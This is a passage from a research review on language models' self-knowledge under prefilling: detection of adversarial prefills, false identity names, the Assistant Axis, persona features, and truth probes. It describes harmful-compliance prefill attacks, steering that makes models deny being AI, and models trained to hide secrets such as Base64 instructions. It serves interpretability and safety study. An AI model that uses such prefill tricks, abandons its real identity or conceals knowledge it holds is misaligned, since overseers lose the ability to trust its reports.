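Part of the explanation seems to be surprise. The surprise of a token is S = −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave it beforehand. Asvin G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a fixed text and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed:

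ΔH ÷ H ≈ *a* × (S − H) ÷ H + β

When a model samples its own tokens normally, S equals H on average, so the first term averages zero and only β remains. In chat format, β was strongly negative, so the model became more certain after each token that was as surprising as expected. Outside chat format, and in the base model, β was close to zero.

With invented values of *a* = 0.2, β = −0.3 and H = 1, an expected token (S = 1) lowers the entropy to 0.7, and a token with a surprise of 5 raises it to 1.5. A false name would be more surprising still. If the model gave the name's first token a probability of one in 10,000, S would be about 9.2. The formula may not hold for a surprise that large, because Asvin G. and Lindsey fitted it to tokens within the model's own range of predictions.

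Asvin G. and Lindsey also steered Llama 3.1 70B's activations along the directions that represent surprise. Steering toward higher surprise raised the entropy, so the model uses this information when it writes. But "recognition" may be too strong a word for the effect, because a model trained to write in one style will predict that style with more confidence. They accept that style could be one of the cues.

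### Comparing a reply with a plan

A chat model often settles on a topic before it writes anything. When Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B to "think of a food", its answers clustered on far fewer foods than the base model's did. When they prefilled a different topic, such as "Haggis is", the chat model's entropy stayed higher for the rest of the reply, whereas the same prefill lowered the base model's entropy.

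Asvin G. and Lindsey then instructed the chat model to answer a question and afterwards report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. To see what the report depended on, they changed the model's cache. The cache holds numbers, called keys and values, that the model stores for each token it reads and uses when it processes later tokens. They replaced the stored numbers for one question with those for another and left the reply unchanged.

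The swap changed the verdict in both directions:

- After "think of a food" and the prefill "Haggis is", the model reported a prefill. With the cache from "Describe haggis" in place, it no longer did. Across five topics, the probability of reporting a prefill started between 0.56 and 0.99. The swap reduced it to below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth.
- When the model chose its own food, it correctly reported no prefill. With the cache from "Describe haggis" in place, it wrongly reported one. Asvin G. and Lindsey produced such a false alarm in all eight topics they tried.

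The false alarms are weak evidence of a stored plan, because the swapped cache also carries the question. An answer about pizza doesn't fit a request to describe haggis, regardless of any stored plan. The first result is harder to explain by the question alone. Haggis is a good answer to "think of a food", so the model must have used something else to flag the prefill. That could be a stored plan or a fresh estimate of how likely it was to choose haggis.

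The swap worked even when made after the reply was complete, just before the verdict, so the model seems to make this comparison only when it has to report on the prefill. The comparison also doesn't rely on surprise. When Asvin G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the change along the entropy and surprise directions, the verdict stayed the same, and the remaining part reproduced the whole effect. So a model's reports and its lower entropy on its own text come from different processes. This makes it less puzzling that detection and resistance don't always occur together, although entropy isn't a measure of resistance.

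An earlier experiment changed the activations more directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then prefilled an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. Claude Opus 4.1 typically called it an accident.

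Lindsey repeated the test after adding an activation pattern for "bread" while the model processed the original sentence, before the prefilled word. Claude Opus 4.1 was now more likely to say that it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind. He tested 50 pairs of sentences and words with two main controls. A pattern for an unrelated word had less effect, so the intervention alone didn't explain the change. Adding the "bread" pattern after the prefill didn't produce a similar effect, so the model wasn't simply responding to the presence of bread in its activations.

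Lindsey concludes that the model uses its earlier activations to determine whether it was responsible for the word. He also describes the possibility that it works out afresh what it would have said, and regards the two as ends of a spectrum. The added pattern might have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looked like a reasonable answer. To check this, he tested whether the model could still copy the sentence accurately. Accurate copying would rule out a simple misreading but not a change in what the sentence seemed to be about.

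A similar problem arises in a dispute over another of Lindsey's experiments, in which models had to report whether he had added a concept to their activations. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found a similar ability in the open-weight Qwen-32B. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that results in open models depended heavily on the prompt, although some of the effect remained under the paper's controls.

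In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition that used only the prompt to push the model toward a concept, without editing its activations. Four open-weight models still often reported an injection. The researchers conclude that such reports may be responses to anything unusual. They didn't test prefills, but a random word prefilled into a reply is unusual as well as foreign, so a model that calls "bread" an accident may only be reporting that the word doesn't fit.

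### Disowning harmful replies

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, put Lindsey's question to ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The prefills made the models start to comply with harmful requests, and each model then had to say whether it had meant its reply or whether it was an accident. The claim rate is the share of replies that a model said it had meant. Their main measure compares this rate for the model's own replies and for prefilled ones:

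recognition gap = P(claim | no prefill) − P(claim | prefill)

They concentrated on requests where the prefill changed the safety of the reply. The models claimed 25.3% of these prefilled replies on average, but this figure is hard to interpret without the rate for untouched replies:

| Model | Claimed its own replies | Claimed prefilled replies | Recognition gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 12.7% | 74.1 |
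| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2% | 8.9% | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.4% | 23.4% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.9% | 77.1% | −9.2 |

Llama 3.3 70B disowned most of its prefilled replies, but also most of the replies it had written itself. On average, the ten models claimed only about 48% of their untouched replies. The question may partly explain this, since a user who asks whether something was an accident seems to expect an apology. Claude Opus 4.5 had no false alarms in the preference test, but that test used a different question.

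Nguyen and colleagues also asked, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" Qwen3-14B denied tampering almost every time, with or without a prefill, so its gap fell from 74.1 points to zero. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B did the same. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B still had gaps of 24.1 and 26.6 points. Whether Qwen3-14B was among the best or the worst at recognising prefills therefore depended only on the question.

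When models disowned a reply, they mostly gave reasons based on its content. About half of the Llama models' rejections cited policy or ethical guidelines, and about half of the Gemma models' rejections described a failure of their safety protocols. The Qwen models most often just said that they hadn't intended the reply. A model that reasons "I wouldn't help with that, so I can't have meant it" can give the right answer without remembering what it had been about to write.

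To check this, Nguyen and colleagues prefilled harmless text on an unrelated subject, as long as the harmful openings. Qwen3-14B claimed 84.1% of these replies as its own, almost the same as the 83.9% it claimed without a prefill, so it seemed to react only to harmful content. Gemma 3 27B claimed only 14.2%, compared with 48.5% without a prefill, so it was reacting to something else, perhaps the sudden change of subject.

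### Removing the refusal direction

The refusal direction is a pattern in a model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and helps produce refusals. Nguyen and colleagues edited the weights of six models so that their layers could no longer write along this direction. They then asked the models again whether they had meant their replies.

The recognition gap fell to within 6 points of zero in all six models, in four of them mainly because the model became more willing to claim prefilled replies. Over the full set of requests, Qwen3-14B's claim rate for prefilled replies rose from 42.1% to 73.6%, while the rate for its own replies fell from 83.9% to 74.1%. This would be expected if the model had been disowning replies because it would normally refuse to write them. Without the tendency to refuse, it had little reason to treat the two kinds of reply differently, so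 its apparent self-knowledge was at least partly reasoning about refusal.

The conclusion also requires that removing some other direction leave the gap unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with ten random directions in each of five models. The figures are recognition gaps in percentage points over the full set of requests.

| Model | Before editing | Without the refusal direction | Without a random direction (average of ten) |
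|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 |

Removing a random direction, which has no particular connection with refusal, closed more than half of the gap in four of the five models. In Qwen3-14B, it closed as much of the gap as removing the refusal direction did. These models' answers about their own replies may be so fragile that almost any edit of this kind disturbs them. General ability hardly changed, so the edits hadn't simply broken the models.

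Gemma 3 27B is the only model in which random directions left the gap intact, but it also disowned harmless prefills most readily, so refusal can't be the only cause of its disowning text. Nguyen and colleagues also couldn't find a direction in the Gemma models whose removal left harmless replies nearly unchanged, which means their edit probably removed more than refusal.

The results for Qwen3-8B most consistently support the refusal explanation. The model didn't disown harmless prefills, and removing the refusal direction closed its gap more than removing any of the ten random directions did. But removing the random directions still closed about three-quarters of the gap. Refusal probably contributes to these reports, but the experiment can't show how much.

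Nguyen and colleagues also trained nine models to claim their own replies and disown prefilled ones. The recognition gap widened in every model with at least 8 billion parameters, but the training didn't carry over to the question about tampering. It also made most of the models more likely to comply with a harmful prefill, by as much as 28.6 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happened because the same weights produce the reply and the later answer about it. A developer therefore can't assume that training a model to recognize prefills will also help it resist them.

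### Detecting a false name

A model that nearly always gives its own name should have a good chance of detecting that "I am Meridian-4" was prefilled, because it would almost never write those words. Detection is much harder for a model whose answer varies. Kimi K2.5 sometimes calls itself Claude without any prefill, so a prefilled "I'm Claude" may be what it would have written. A system prompt that names the assistant Meridian-4 should also make the prefill hard to detect, since the model would then be likely to use that name itself.

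Qwen3-14B disowned harmful text but claimed harmless text as its own. A model like this may have no reason to disown an invented name, which is unlikely to trigger a refusal.

A test with names would have to separate recognising foreign text from checking facts. A researcher could take a model's usual introduction and prepare four prefills:

| | The model's usual wording | Another model's wording |
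|---|---|---|
| Real name | Prefill 1 | Prefill 2 |
| False name | Prefill 3 | Prefill 4 |

The researcher would record whether the model returned to its real name, then ask whether it had written the opening. A model that only checked facts would deny writing prefills 3 and 4, which give a false name. A model that relied on style, as the Claude models mostly did with preferences, would deny writing prefills 2 and 4, which use unfamiliar wording, even though prefill 2 gives its real name. It would also say it wrote prefill 3, because the false name there appears in its own style.

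## What a model represents while it claims another identity

One sentence in a system prompt can reverse a model's preference for its own name, but the model's words alone can't show whether it is only playing a role. With open-weight models, researchers can also compare a model's activations when it states different identities. They have mostly set those identities in system prompts, so applying the results to a prefilled name is an inference.

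### Three possibilities

A model computes its output from its activations, so something inside it must differ when it writes "Meridian-4" instead of its own name. How much else differs is less clear, and there are three main possibilities:

- Only the output changes. The model picks words that fit the false name, and the rest of the Assistant persona stays in place.
- The model represents a role alongside the Assistant persona, so a researcher can find signs of both in the same reply.
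- The role displaces the Assistant persona and leaves little trace of it in the activations.

Each possibility predicts different measurements:

| Measurement | Only the output changes | Role alongside the Assistant | Assistant displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position along a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters | Close to the Assistant's usual position | Part of the way toward other characters | Among the other characters |
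| Activity linked with the Assistant's traits and identity | Unchanged | Still present, with activity linked to the role added | Mostly absent |
| Truth probe applied to false claims that suit the role | Scores them as false | Scores them as false or in between | Scores them as true |

Averages can hide the difference between the last two columns. If a model's position is halfway on average over 100 replies, every reply might be halfway, or 50 might be at each end. The first pattern suggests a role alongside the Assistant, and the second suggests that the role completely displaces the Assistant in half of the replies.

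### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to find a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. They used system prompts to instruct each model to act as each of 275 characters, such as an editor, an oracle or a ghost, with five prompts per character. The model answered 240 questions under each prompt, and another model filtered out replies that didn't express the character well enough.

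Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over each character's replies at a layer halfway through the model. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most, in descending order. In all three models, the first direction had theatrical or fantastical characters at one end and jobs such as reviewer and consultant at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end of this direction, but nearer the middle of the next nine.

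They defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as a difference between two averages:

*v* = average *h* as the default Assistant − average *h* in fully played roles

This direction was close to the first direction from the analysis. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap.

Lu and colleagues next tested whether the axis affects what a model says about itself. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions including "Who are you?" and "What is your name?" Without steering, Llama and the other two models typically took on the role but still identified themselves as AIs. One reply, for example, combined "I am a language model" with an offer of legal advice.

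The researchers then steered away from the Assistant by adding a negative multiple of *v* at every token. Llama increasingly stopped identifying as an AI. It became the most likely of the three models to speak as someone else, and its characters were evenly split between human and nonhuman. Qwen mostly claimed to be human. In the role of a debugger, it had said it was Qwen, made by Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, but after steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, poetic style.

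Gemma's answers show that a model's stated name and its claim to be an AI can change separately. When playing a psychologist, it called itself Dr. Lex before steering, but added that as an AI it had no real name. After steering, it called itself Dr. Evelyn Veritas and no longer mentioned being an AI.

The unsteered replies combine the role with the Assistant, which fits the idea that the model represents the role alongside the Assistant. The steered replies show that this direction can affect stated identity, but not that an ordinary system prompt or prefill moves the activations that far.

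The axis also separates the Assistant from other kinds of character, but not from other AI assistants. The judge model had instructions to count a reply as the Assistant's if the speaker claimed to be an AI or named an AI company as its maker, so "I am Meridian-4, an AI made by Meridian Labs" would probably have counted. A model could therefore accept a rival or invented AI name without moving far along this axis, so a small movement wouldn't show that it still represented itself under its real name.

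The study used prefills only with base models, and the prefills contained no names. Lu and colleagues started a text with "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as" and steered the base model with the axis from the matching chat model. Steering toward the Assistant led to completions with more therapists and consultants and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. The axis therefore seems to build on helpful human characters from pretraining, and later training seems to add being an AI.

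### Moving along the axis during a conversation

Lu and colleagues also developed a way to stop a model from moving too far from the Assistant, which they call activation capping. If *v* has length one and τ is the lowest position they allow, capping changes the activations as follows:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

The formula raises *h*·*v* to τ when it is lower and otherwise changes nothing. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of general ability.

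In one conversation, the user told Qwen to be a broker who sells inside information. With its activations capped to keep them in the Assistant's usual range, Qwen still accepted the role but refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. So a model can claim a role while its activations stay in that range, at least when a researcher holds them there.

Without capping, Qwen's activations moved away from the Assistant when the user asked about the broker's background and moved back when the user asked for practical explanations. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in longer conversations where no one had assigned a role. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis. Coding and writing tasks kept the models near the Assistant, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own awareness moved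 them away.

The choice of follow-up questions could complicate a test of whether a false name persists. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet after the prefill "I am Meridian-4", the model's activations might return to their usual range, but the model could still repeat the name because it remains in the conversation. Questions about Meridian-4's history might move the activations away from that range and strengthen the role they were meant to measure.

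### The axis in other languages

Lu and colleagues worked in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated their method in 31 languages, mainly on Qwen3-32B, with 30 roles and 50 questions. It also used system prompts to set the roles.

The Assistant axes for other languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.743 with the English axis, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two English runs matched at 0.969, and the other axes should have come about as close to the English one if the model had one Assistant direction for all languages. Two Swahili runs matched at 0.886, so random variation explains only a small part of the gap.

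Languages with more web text tended to have axes closer to the English one (rank correlation 0.774). In those languages, the default Assistant was also further from the roles. In languages with little web text, ordinary replies already lay nearer the role-playing end of the English axis, so the same push might bring out another character. Yoo and colleagues relied on machine translations that no person had checked, and poor translations could explain part of this pattern.

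Chinese was an exception. Among languages with plenty of web text, it had the axis least similar to the English one (0.621), yet its default Assistant was further from its roles than in any of the other 30 languages. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's developer, a Chinese company, may have trained a somewhat different assistant in Chinese, with more emphasis on following rules, but they couldn't check this without access to the training data.

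These results don't match well with the pattern of wrong names that models give in some languages. In the sweep of 190 models, wrong names were most common in Japanese, which has a large share of web text. A model might have a clear Assistant persona in Japanese without having learned which name goes with it.

The language of the axis had a slight effect on steering. Yoo and colleagues tested harmful requests in nine languages, combined with a prompt that assigned a harmful role. The rate of harmful replies was 2.1 percentage points higher when they steered away from the Assistant along each language's own axis than along the English one. Researchers measuring the effect of a Chinese prefill should therefore use an axis from Chinese conversations.

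### Which texts a persona claims as its own

A role can also affect which texts a model identifies as its own. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) tested this without prefills on Llama 3.1 70B, using 22 personas that included a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles under system prompts such as "You are a pirate". It then answered whether it had written each summary, once under each persona and once as the ordinary Assistant.

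The results form a matrix with one row for each reader and one column for each writer. Every cell gives the average probability that the reader claimed the writer's summaries. These are some of the cells:

| Reader | Writer | Probability of claiming the text |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Librarian | 0.89 |
| Assistant | Pirate | 0.05 |
| Pirate | Dragon | 0.97 |
| Dragon | Pirate | 0.30 |
| Dragon | Poet | 0.96 |
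| Poet | Dragon | 0.18 |

Personas claimed their own summaries with an average probability of 0.78, and no reader claimed a persona's summaries more often than that persona did. The personas also fell into two groups. One group included the librarian, the professor and other plain writers, who often claimed one another's text and whose text the Assistant also claimed. The other included the pirate, the dragon and other theatrical personas.

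The Assistant's claims were the easiest to predict. Asvin G. measured the distance at an early layer between the model's average activations as the Assistant and under each persona. The greater the distance, the less often the Assistant claimed that persona's text (*r* = −0.88). For the other readers, the corresponding correlation averaged only −0.26 and was positive for some.

The Assistant was also useful for predicting what the theatrical readers would claim. The best predictor compared the model's output entropy on the same text under two prompts:

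advantage = H(text, read as the Assistant) − H(text, read as the persona)

A pirate, for example, tended to claim a text if the model was more certain of its wording as a pirate than as the Assistant. Asvin G. then replaced the Assistant in this comparison with each of the 22 personas in turn. The Assistant was among the three best of the 23 choices for seven of the eight most distinctive readers, but it ranked between 15th and 22nd for readers close to the Assistant.

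Asvin G. suggests, in what he describes as a speculative idea, that a model playing a pirate weighs whether the pirate or the Assistant wrote a text. This would require the Assistant to remain available during the role. However, he obtained the Assistant's entropy by running the model again under a different prompt, so the correlation doesn't show that the model makes this comparison while it plays the pirate.

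Asvin G. also argues that the model can easily reach the Assistant because each persona is an offset from the Assistant. But any point can serve as the origin, so one could equally describe every persona as an offset from the librarian. His claim needs evidence that the model itself uses the Assistant as its starting point. His rule also predicts only part of what the model claims. For readers he had left out, the predicted and actual claims correlated at 0.47, which accounts for a little over a fifth of the variation.

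A smaller experiment more closely resembled a long prefill. Llama played a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, and in each role answered a question about looking at the stars. Asvin G. then fed the finished answers back to it, token by token, under a prompt for a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, the model's average surprise was two to three times as high as under the matching role prompt. The gap had narrowed considerably by token 80, as the model's predictions adapted to the role's voice.

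If a prefill works the same way, a page written as Meridian-4 should change the model's predictions much more than the few tokens of "I am Meridian-4" do.

### Features shared by the Assistant and its roles

The Assistant Axis compresses a whole persona into one number. To see which parts of the Assistant remain during a role, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of many possible directions:

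*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a fixed list of numbers, each *d* is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, and each *a* is the amount of that direction, which is never negative. The autoencoder has tens of thousands of directions, but it is trained to use few at a time, so most amounts are zero for any given token. A direction together with its amount is a feature. Researchers work out what a feature does by checking when it is active and steering with it.

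Danilov and colleagues mainly studied Gemma-3-4B at an early, a middle and a late layer. The model replied to emotional messages either as the ordinary Assistant or in one of four roles set by system prompts: Jamy the janitor, Jane the English teacher, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy. In a third setting, the model wrote short stories about characters. As a check, the researchers also had it continue story openings they supplied, but they never prefilled a claim about the model's identity.

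They then steered with individual features while the model introduced itself, either as Gemma or in a new role such as Lyra, an elven archivist. The most relevant features had three kinds of effect:

- Four early features brought the Assistant back as a commentator, so that the model discussed how it would play a role instead of playing it. Most of them did this even after the role had already replied.
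- Others made a role describe itself as an AI or as something close to one. The one in the late layer represented the narrower idea of Gemma as a language model made by Google.
- A further group kept the role but gave it the Assistant's habits, such as offering help or reassuring the user.

Steering that targeted something else could also change the stated name. When Danilov and colleagues steered the model toward a childlike tone, its introduction began "Hi! I'm called Gemini." This is a single published example and may be an accident of sampling, but it shows that the name can change without directly steering a feature for it.

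The voice could also change while the name stayed the same. The researchers repeated the study on Llama 3.1 8B and suppressed a feature linked with immersion in a role. The model still called itself Lyra, but it now described itself as an expert in information management instead of an elf honoured to serve in a magnificent library.

Danilov and colleagues also counted how often these features were active without steering. The table gives the share of replies in each setting where the features were active. The story figures come from stories the model wrote on request.

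| Features | Assistant | Roles | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's habits, Gemma (average) | 81.8% | 56.6% | At most 2.2% |
| Assistant's habits and identity, Llama (average) | 74.2% | 56.4% | At most 0.1% |
| An immersion feature, Gemma | 4.3% | 45% to 100% | 100% |
| An immersion feature, Llama | 0% | 99.8% to 100% | 100% |

In the four roles, much of the activity linked with the Assistant remained and activity linked with immersion also appeared, as the second possibility predicts. In later layers, the roles shared fewer features with the Assistant, and features for each role's own subject and style became more common.

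The contrast with stories is less informative than it looks because the Assistant and the roles answered almost the same emotional messages, while the stories had no upset user to answer. A feature for comforting the user was active in at least 99.5% of replies from the Assistant and all four roles. That feature could represent something the Assistant and the roles have in common, or just the task of answering someone who is upset. A better comparison would have a story character reply to the same messages.

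An invented AI assistant such as Meridian-4 would probably keep more of the Assistant's features than a janitor or a dog would, since the factory robot kept more of them than the other three roles did. The most useful feature to watch would be the late one for Gemma as a Google model, which was active in 11% to 67.7% of replies across the four roles. If it stayed active after the prefill "I am Meridian-4", the model would still be representing information about its real maker while claiming another name.

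### Truth probes during role-play

A role usually comes with beliefs as well as a name. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether a model that plays Darwin also represents Darwin's mistaken beliefs as true. The study used Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B with 15 historical personas, ten of them real people and five general types.

For each persona, the researchers prepared 120 false statements that people in the persona's time believed, such as that light travels through a substance called the aether. They also prepared 120 false statements on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. Because all the statements are false, any difference between the two groups should come from the persona.

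Sturgeon and colleagues trained the probe on 800 true and 800 false factual statements, using the activations at the last token of each. They rescaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1:

truth score = (score − average for false statements) ÷ (average for true statements − average for false statements)

The statements appeared in the user's turn, so the main results describe how a model playing a role represents a claim it reads. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results when the statements were in the assistant's turn.

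They produced the personas in four ways: they wrote a detailed system prompt, put up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life in the conversation without naming the person, fine-tuned the model on 300 in-character answers, or used Maiya and colleagues' Open Character Training. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.

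With a system prompt, Llama answered as the persona every time it was asked about its name, birthplace or occupation, and after fine-tuning it did so 98.4% of the time. But the truth scores of the persona's mistaken beliefs hardly changed. Fine-tuning raised them by 0.05 in Llama and 0.04 in Qwen.

The persona still had some effect. With each method (prompting, in-context examples and fine-tuning), Llama's scores for falsehoods the persona believed rose relative to its scores for those the persona rejected. This relative increase was largest after fine-tuning, almost as large with a system prompt, and about half as large with 32 in-context examples. Even so, the believed falsehoods averaged 0.43 after fine-tuning, while facts accepted in the persona's time and still true averaged 0.86.

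Sturgeon and colleagues also tested behaviour, this time using prefills. They put a false belief in the assistant's turn, in the persona's own words, and then had the user ask, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the belief. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Training | Rise in truth score | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from the false claim |
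|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The misaligned model was tested on different statements, and its rise of 0.28 is for claims that deny or praise historical atrocities, where the effect was largest. Sturgeon and colleagues describe 0.124 as the rise in one place and as the gap between believed and rejected falsehoods in another, so the middle figure is uncertain.

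A short course of in-character training changed what the model said, but the model still withdrew its mistaken claims easily. Open Character Training made the model defend them, and in Llama it also lowered the truth scores of modern facts that the persona's era rejected. This is some evidence of partial displacement, but producing it took far more than a new name in a prompt.

The models often withdrew a false claim while staying in the role. A model can keep speaking as Darwin after withdrawing one of Darwin's mistaken claims. Similarly, a model prefilled as Meridian-4 might admit that Meridian Labs doesn't exist but still call itself Meridian-4.

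A truth probe would be harder to apply to a stated identity than to a claim that the aether exists, because the truth of "Meridian Labs made me" depends on whom "me" refers to. A high score could mean that the model falsely believes Meridian Labs made it, or that it correctly represents what would be true of the character. Statements without "I" or "me" would avoid part of this problem. For Gemma, a researcher could compare the probe's scores for "Google trained the model that is writing this reply" and the same sentence about Meridian Labs, before and after the prefill.

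### What a probe cannot show

A probe's success can be misleading because the probe can read information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model has only two numbers in *h*. The first is 1 whenever "Meridian-4" appears in the conversation, and the second is 1 only when the model is about to use that name for itself. If only the second number affects the next token, a probe that reads the first will detect the name perfectly, but ablating the first won't change the reply.

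A probe that distinguishes replies prefilled with "I am Meridian-4" from those prefilled with "I am Gemma" may only detect which name is in the text. To show that it detects the claimed identity, it would also need to distinguish "I am Meridian-4" from "You asked about Meridian-4", where the name is present but the model doesn't claim it.

A probe can also detect a property other than the one it was trained to find. Beliefs that people once held tend to sound more plausible than claims nobody accepted, so a truth probe might partly measure plausibility. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this objection and found that the direction separating believed from rejected falsehoods had almost no overlap with the truth direction. This rules out the simplest form of the objection, but not every form.

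A model may still represent information that a probe fails to detect. In Llama, a probe trained on plain text ranked true statements above false ones 92% of the time in chat format at layer 56, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. A researcher who looked only at those layers might have concluded that they held no information about truth, when the probe had merely failed to carry over to the chat format.

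Asvin G.'s experiments show that a probe can also understate a direction's importance. No single probe of his correlated with Llama's authorship claims above about 0.6. Yet steering along a direction linked with output entropy moved the probability that Llama would claim a text from about 0.99 to 0.05, even for texts that people had written. The effect came mostly from activations at the tokens before the text, so a probe applied only to the text's tokens would have missed much of it.

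Steering experiments need controls too, because steering strongly enough in almost any direction changes the output. Danilov and colleagues tested 50 random directions at each layer, and between 20 and 36 of them met the same criterion for a consistent effect that was used for real features. None of the random directions brought back the Assistant, so that effect seems specific to the identified features.

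Even a specific steering effect only shows what a model does after a researcher changes its activations by a chosen amount. Steering made Qwen identify as Alex Carter, but a prefilled name might change the activations much less, or in a different direction. A researcher could measure the change that "I am Meridian-4" causes, compared with a prefill that gives the model's real name, and then reverse that change as the model continues. If the model went back to its real name, but did not when a random change of the same size was reversed, the measured change would be part of the reason it had accepted the false name.

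## What an identity override does and does not prove

When a model drops its trained name for one that a developer prefilled, it is tempting to conclude that the model never represented an identity at all. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a user asks whether it is Meridian-4, the model says no.
2. After the prefill "I am Meridian-4", it goes along with the name.
3. If the model really represented who it is, that representation would survive a few supplied words.
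4. So the denial is a surface habit, and there is no identity beneath it.

The conclusion contains two claims, that the denial is shallow and that nothing lies beneath it. An experiment can support the first without supporting the second.

### Denying a name and accepting it

The argument only works if the model denies the false name, and some models don't. When Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer service which version of Claude it was, it routinely said Claude 2.0.

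Even a firm denial that it is Meridian-4 may reveal little about a model's identity, because the model might simply be biased toward answering "no". Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a similar case in *The Persona Selection Model*. When asked "Is 3 + 5 = 8?", Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, but began its visible answer by calling the sum incorrect, then reversed itself and apologised. They attribute this to a strong bias toward answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. To check for such a bias, a researcher should also ask the same question using the model's real name. If the model denies that too, its denials are not evidence about its identity.

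This example supports the first claim in the conclusion, since a denial can be a habit. It counts against the second, because the model had just worked out the correct answer.

The premise about acceptance is ambiguous. A model that writes "Meridian Labs" after "I am Meridian-4, made by" has only continued the text, which is the first grade of acceptance. The argument requires acceptance in a much stronger sense, and completing the sentence can't show that the model no longer represents itself as anything else.

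### Would a real representation survive?

The third premise fails in a simpler case. If a researcher prefills "3" as the answer to 1 + 1, many models continue from the error. In Tsui's tests, adding the word "Wait" was usually enough to get the right answer, so the models still represented it. The third premise would wrongly imply that they don't represent what 1 + 1 is and only have a habit of writing "2".

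A model can continue a text without representing it as true. Llama 3.3 70B answered every question about its name and birthplace as Darwin or another historical figure, but this hardly changed how a truth probe scored that figure's mistaken beliefs. *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes conversations in which a model tells a falsehood without being instructed to lie, because its earlier turns already contain lies.

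A model that accepts a prefilled identity may be role-playing, or it may just be continuing consistently with the text so far. In either case, it could still have information about its real name.

A prefill doesn't change a model's parameters. If the developer deletes the prefill and asks again, the model gives its trained name as often as before, so whatever training stored is still there. The premise must therefore be about the representation that is active while the model writes its reply.

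Information that a system uses can be real and still be easy to change. A ship's autopilot stores a heading as a few digits, which anyone at the controls can replace. The old heading was still real, because it steered the ship until someone changed it. A model's representation of its name might work the same way, in which case the prefill would show only that the representation isn't robust.

If a model's stated identity survived the override, that wouldn't prove much either. A developer could train a model on hundreds of replies that begin with a false name and then correct it. The model might learn to make the correction as mechanically as it had learned the original denial.

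### Secrets that a prefill uncovers

Other experiments have broken a trained denial with a prefill when the researchers already knew what lay beneath it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact but deny knowing it, and then tried to recover the fact. They made three kinds of model:

- The secret-word models, based on Gemma 2 9B, played a guessing game. Each trained on 300 conversations that hinted at one word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") without ever containing it, and on 150 in which the assistant refused to reveal it.
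- The hidden-instruction model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, received an instruction such as "reply in the Polish language" in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. It learned to follow the instruction without decoding it for the user.
- The user-gender models, also based on Gemma 2 9B, trained on 500 answers that suited either a woman or a man. For example, the "female" version recommended 18 mg of iron a day and the "male" version 8 mg. When a user asked about their own gender, both versions said they couldn't tell.

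Cywiński and colleagues first checked that the models had learned their secrets. The user-gender models, for instance, answered 400 two-choice questions whose correct answers depended on the user's gender. On tests like this, all three kinds of model did about as well as an untrained version that had the secret in its prompt.

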